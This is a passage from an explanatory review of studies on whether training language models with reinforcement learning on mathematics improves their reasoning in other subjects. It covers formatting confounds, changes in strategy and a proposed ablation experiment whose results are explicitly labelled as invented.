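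The two studies can both be right because they used different models and mostly different test subjects. Zhu and colleagues also trained for longer, on 64 problems at each of 200 steps, whereas Yang and colleagues went through their 1,000 problems twice. It is too early to call mathematics a good or bad subject for general training.

In other experiments, there is hardly any gain to carry over. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, used ordinary GRPO as a baseline for their own method. They trained Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on mathematics and on three sets of general reasoning and knowledge questions:

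| Model size (parameters) | Mathematics average, before and after | Average on other subjects, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 19.3% → 20.2% | 7.8% → 8.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.4% → 27.2% | 39.2% → 38.9% |
| 7 billion | 33.9% → 34.6% | 38.0% → 37.4% |

All three models gained less than a point even in mathematics, so their flat results in other subjects are weak evidence about whether a large gain would transfer. The choice of mathematics problems also mattered, as the 7-billion-parameter model's average on the other subjects rose to 39.8% when it trained on a different collection.

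### Separating reasoning from formatting

A study that stayed within mathematics gives some of the clearest evidence on formatting. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) created false statements by removing a condition from true theorems. For example, a prime number that divides ab must also divide a or b. Without the word "prime", the statement is false, because 4 divides 2 × 2 but doesn't divide 2. The model had to find such a counterexample, and a program checked it.

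They trained Qwen3-4B with SFT on counterexamples and then with GRPO, and tested it on ordinary mathematics problems. The trained results below are averages over four seeds, for a reward based only on the outcome:

| Test | Untrained | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 83% | 82% | 88% |
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 13% | 55% | 65% |
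| College mathematics (from MMLU) | 34% | 54% | 72% |

On MATH-500, 42 of the 52 points gained came from SFT. Zouak and colleagues explain that the untrained model scored low largely because it didn't follow the answer format, which SFT taught it. On GSM8K, the untrained model already formatted its answers well. SFT didn't help there, but reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 88%. This gain is much better evidence of improved reasoning than the larger one on MATH-500.

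Still, some of the 5-point gain could come from the trained model finishing more answers. On another test in the paper, the untrained model ran out of tokens before giving a verdict on 62% of the items. If it also left some GSM8K answers unfinished, a model that learned to write more concisely would score higher without reasoning any better.

The same problem affects tests in other subjects. Cui and colleagues' untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.1% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions on which guessing would score about 50%. The model must have failed to give a usable answer nearly every time, so its score is almost no evidence of how well it reasons. Transfer tests are more informative when the untrained model already answers in the right format and within the token limit. The largest reported gains often start from very low scores, so they are some of the least trustworthy.

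### Signs that a way of working carried over

Cheng and colleagues looked at how their Qwen model reasoned in other subjects. They collected 16 responses from the untrained and trained versions to each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. A judge model described the main strategy in each response, then grouped the descriptions without information about which version had produced the responses.

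The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training on mathematics. The largest falls were in programming, which the model hadn't practised. One programming problem was to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least a given distance apart in a list. The untrained model used binary search, an efficient way to search sorted numbers, in eight of its 16 responses, while the trained model used it in all 16.

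This is good evidence that mathematical training changed how the model approached programming, but weaker evidence that the model gained new strategies. In 12.7% of its responses, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 responses to the same question. But a strategy that the untrained model used 5% of the time would still have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. Cheng and colleagues also didn't test whether the change of strategy caused the higher programming scores.

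Zouak and colleagues' model could write "NONE" instead of giving a counterexample, and this behaviour seems to have mattered on a new kind of question. "NONE" was never correct in training, where every claim was false, but it was the right response to the 347 true theorems in a separate test.

They compared two rewards. The outcome-only reward gave 0 for either "NONE" or a wrong counterexample. The partial-credit reward gave at least 0.10 for a readable wrong counterexample and deducted 0.20 for "NONE". Models trained with the two rewards disproved similar shares of false claims, 46% and 49%. In the run they analysed in detail, the outcome-only model wrote "NONE" on 10% of the false claims and the partial-credit model on 2%.

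On the true theorems, the outcome-only models gave the right response 66% of the time and the partial-credit models 33%. So a habit that made little difference to success in training may have made a large difference on the new questions. However, both tasks were mathematical, and the researchers changed the reward rather than the habit itself.

### How to test whether a behaviour transfers

A direct test would count a behaviour in the new subject, then suppress it and measure the loss of accuracy. Researchers could train a 4-billion-parameter base model on mathematics and test whether verification carries over to questions about tables. The experiment might work like this:

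1. Give the untrained and trained models the same table questions. Count the checks per response and per 1,000 tokens, using a judge model that the researchers have tested against human labels for this subject.
2. Generate new responses one sentence at a time. Whenever the judge labels a sentence as a check, discard it and sample a replacement that isn't one.
3. Repeat the process, but discard the same number of ordinary sentences instead. This placebo shows how much accuracy falls just because of the interruptions.

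Cui and colleagues used a similar control when they tested whether instructions could steer a model towards particular strategies. They compared the strategy instructions with placebos of the same length and form that didn't describe a strategy, and the placebos had almost no effect. Researchers could also tell the model not to check its work, which would be easier than replacing sentences, but the model might ignore the instruction.

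Suppose the experiment gave these (invented) results:

| | Ordinary sentences replaced | Checks replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 39% | 37% |
| Trained model | 47% | 40% |

The trained model leads by 8 points with its checks in place and by 3 points without them, so about 5 of the 8 points depend on checking. That would be good evidence that a useful behaviour had transferred. With 4,000 questions per condition, the 95% margin of error on those 5 points would be about 3 points.

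If checks became more common but replacing them did not lower accuracy, the checking habit would have transferred without helping. If accuracy rose while checks stayed as rare as before, the gain would have to come from something else, such as formatting or a better choice of strategy.
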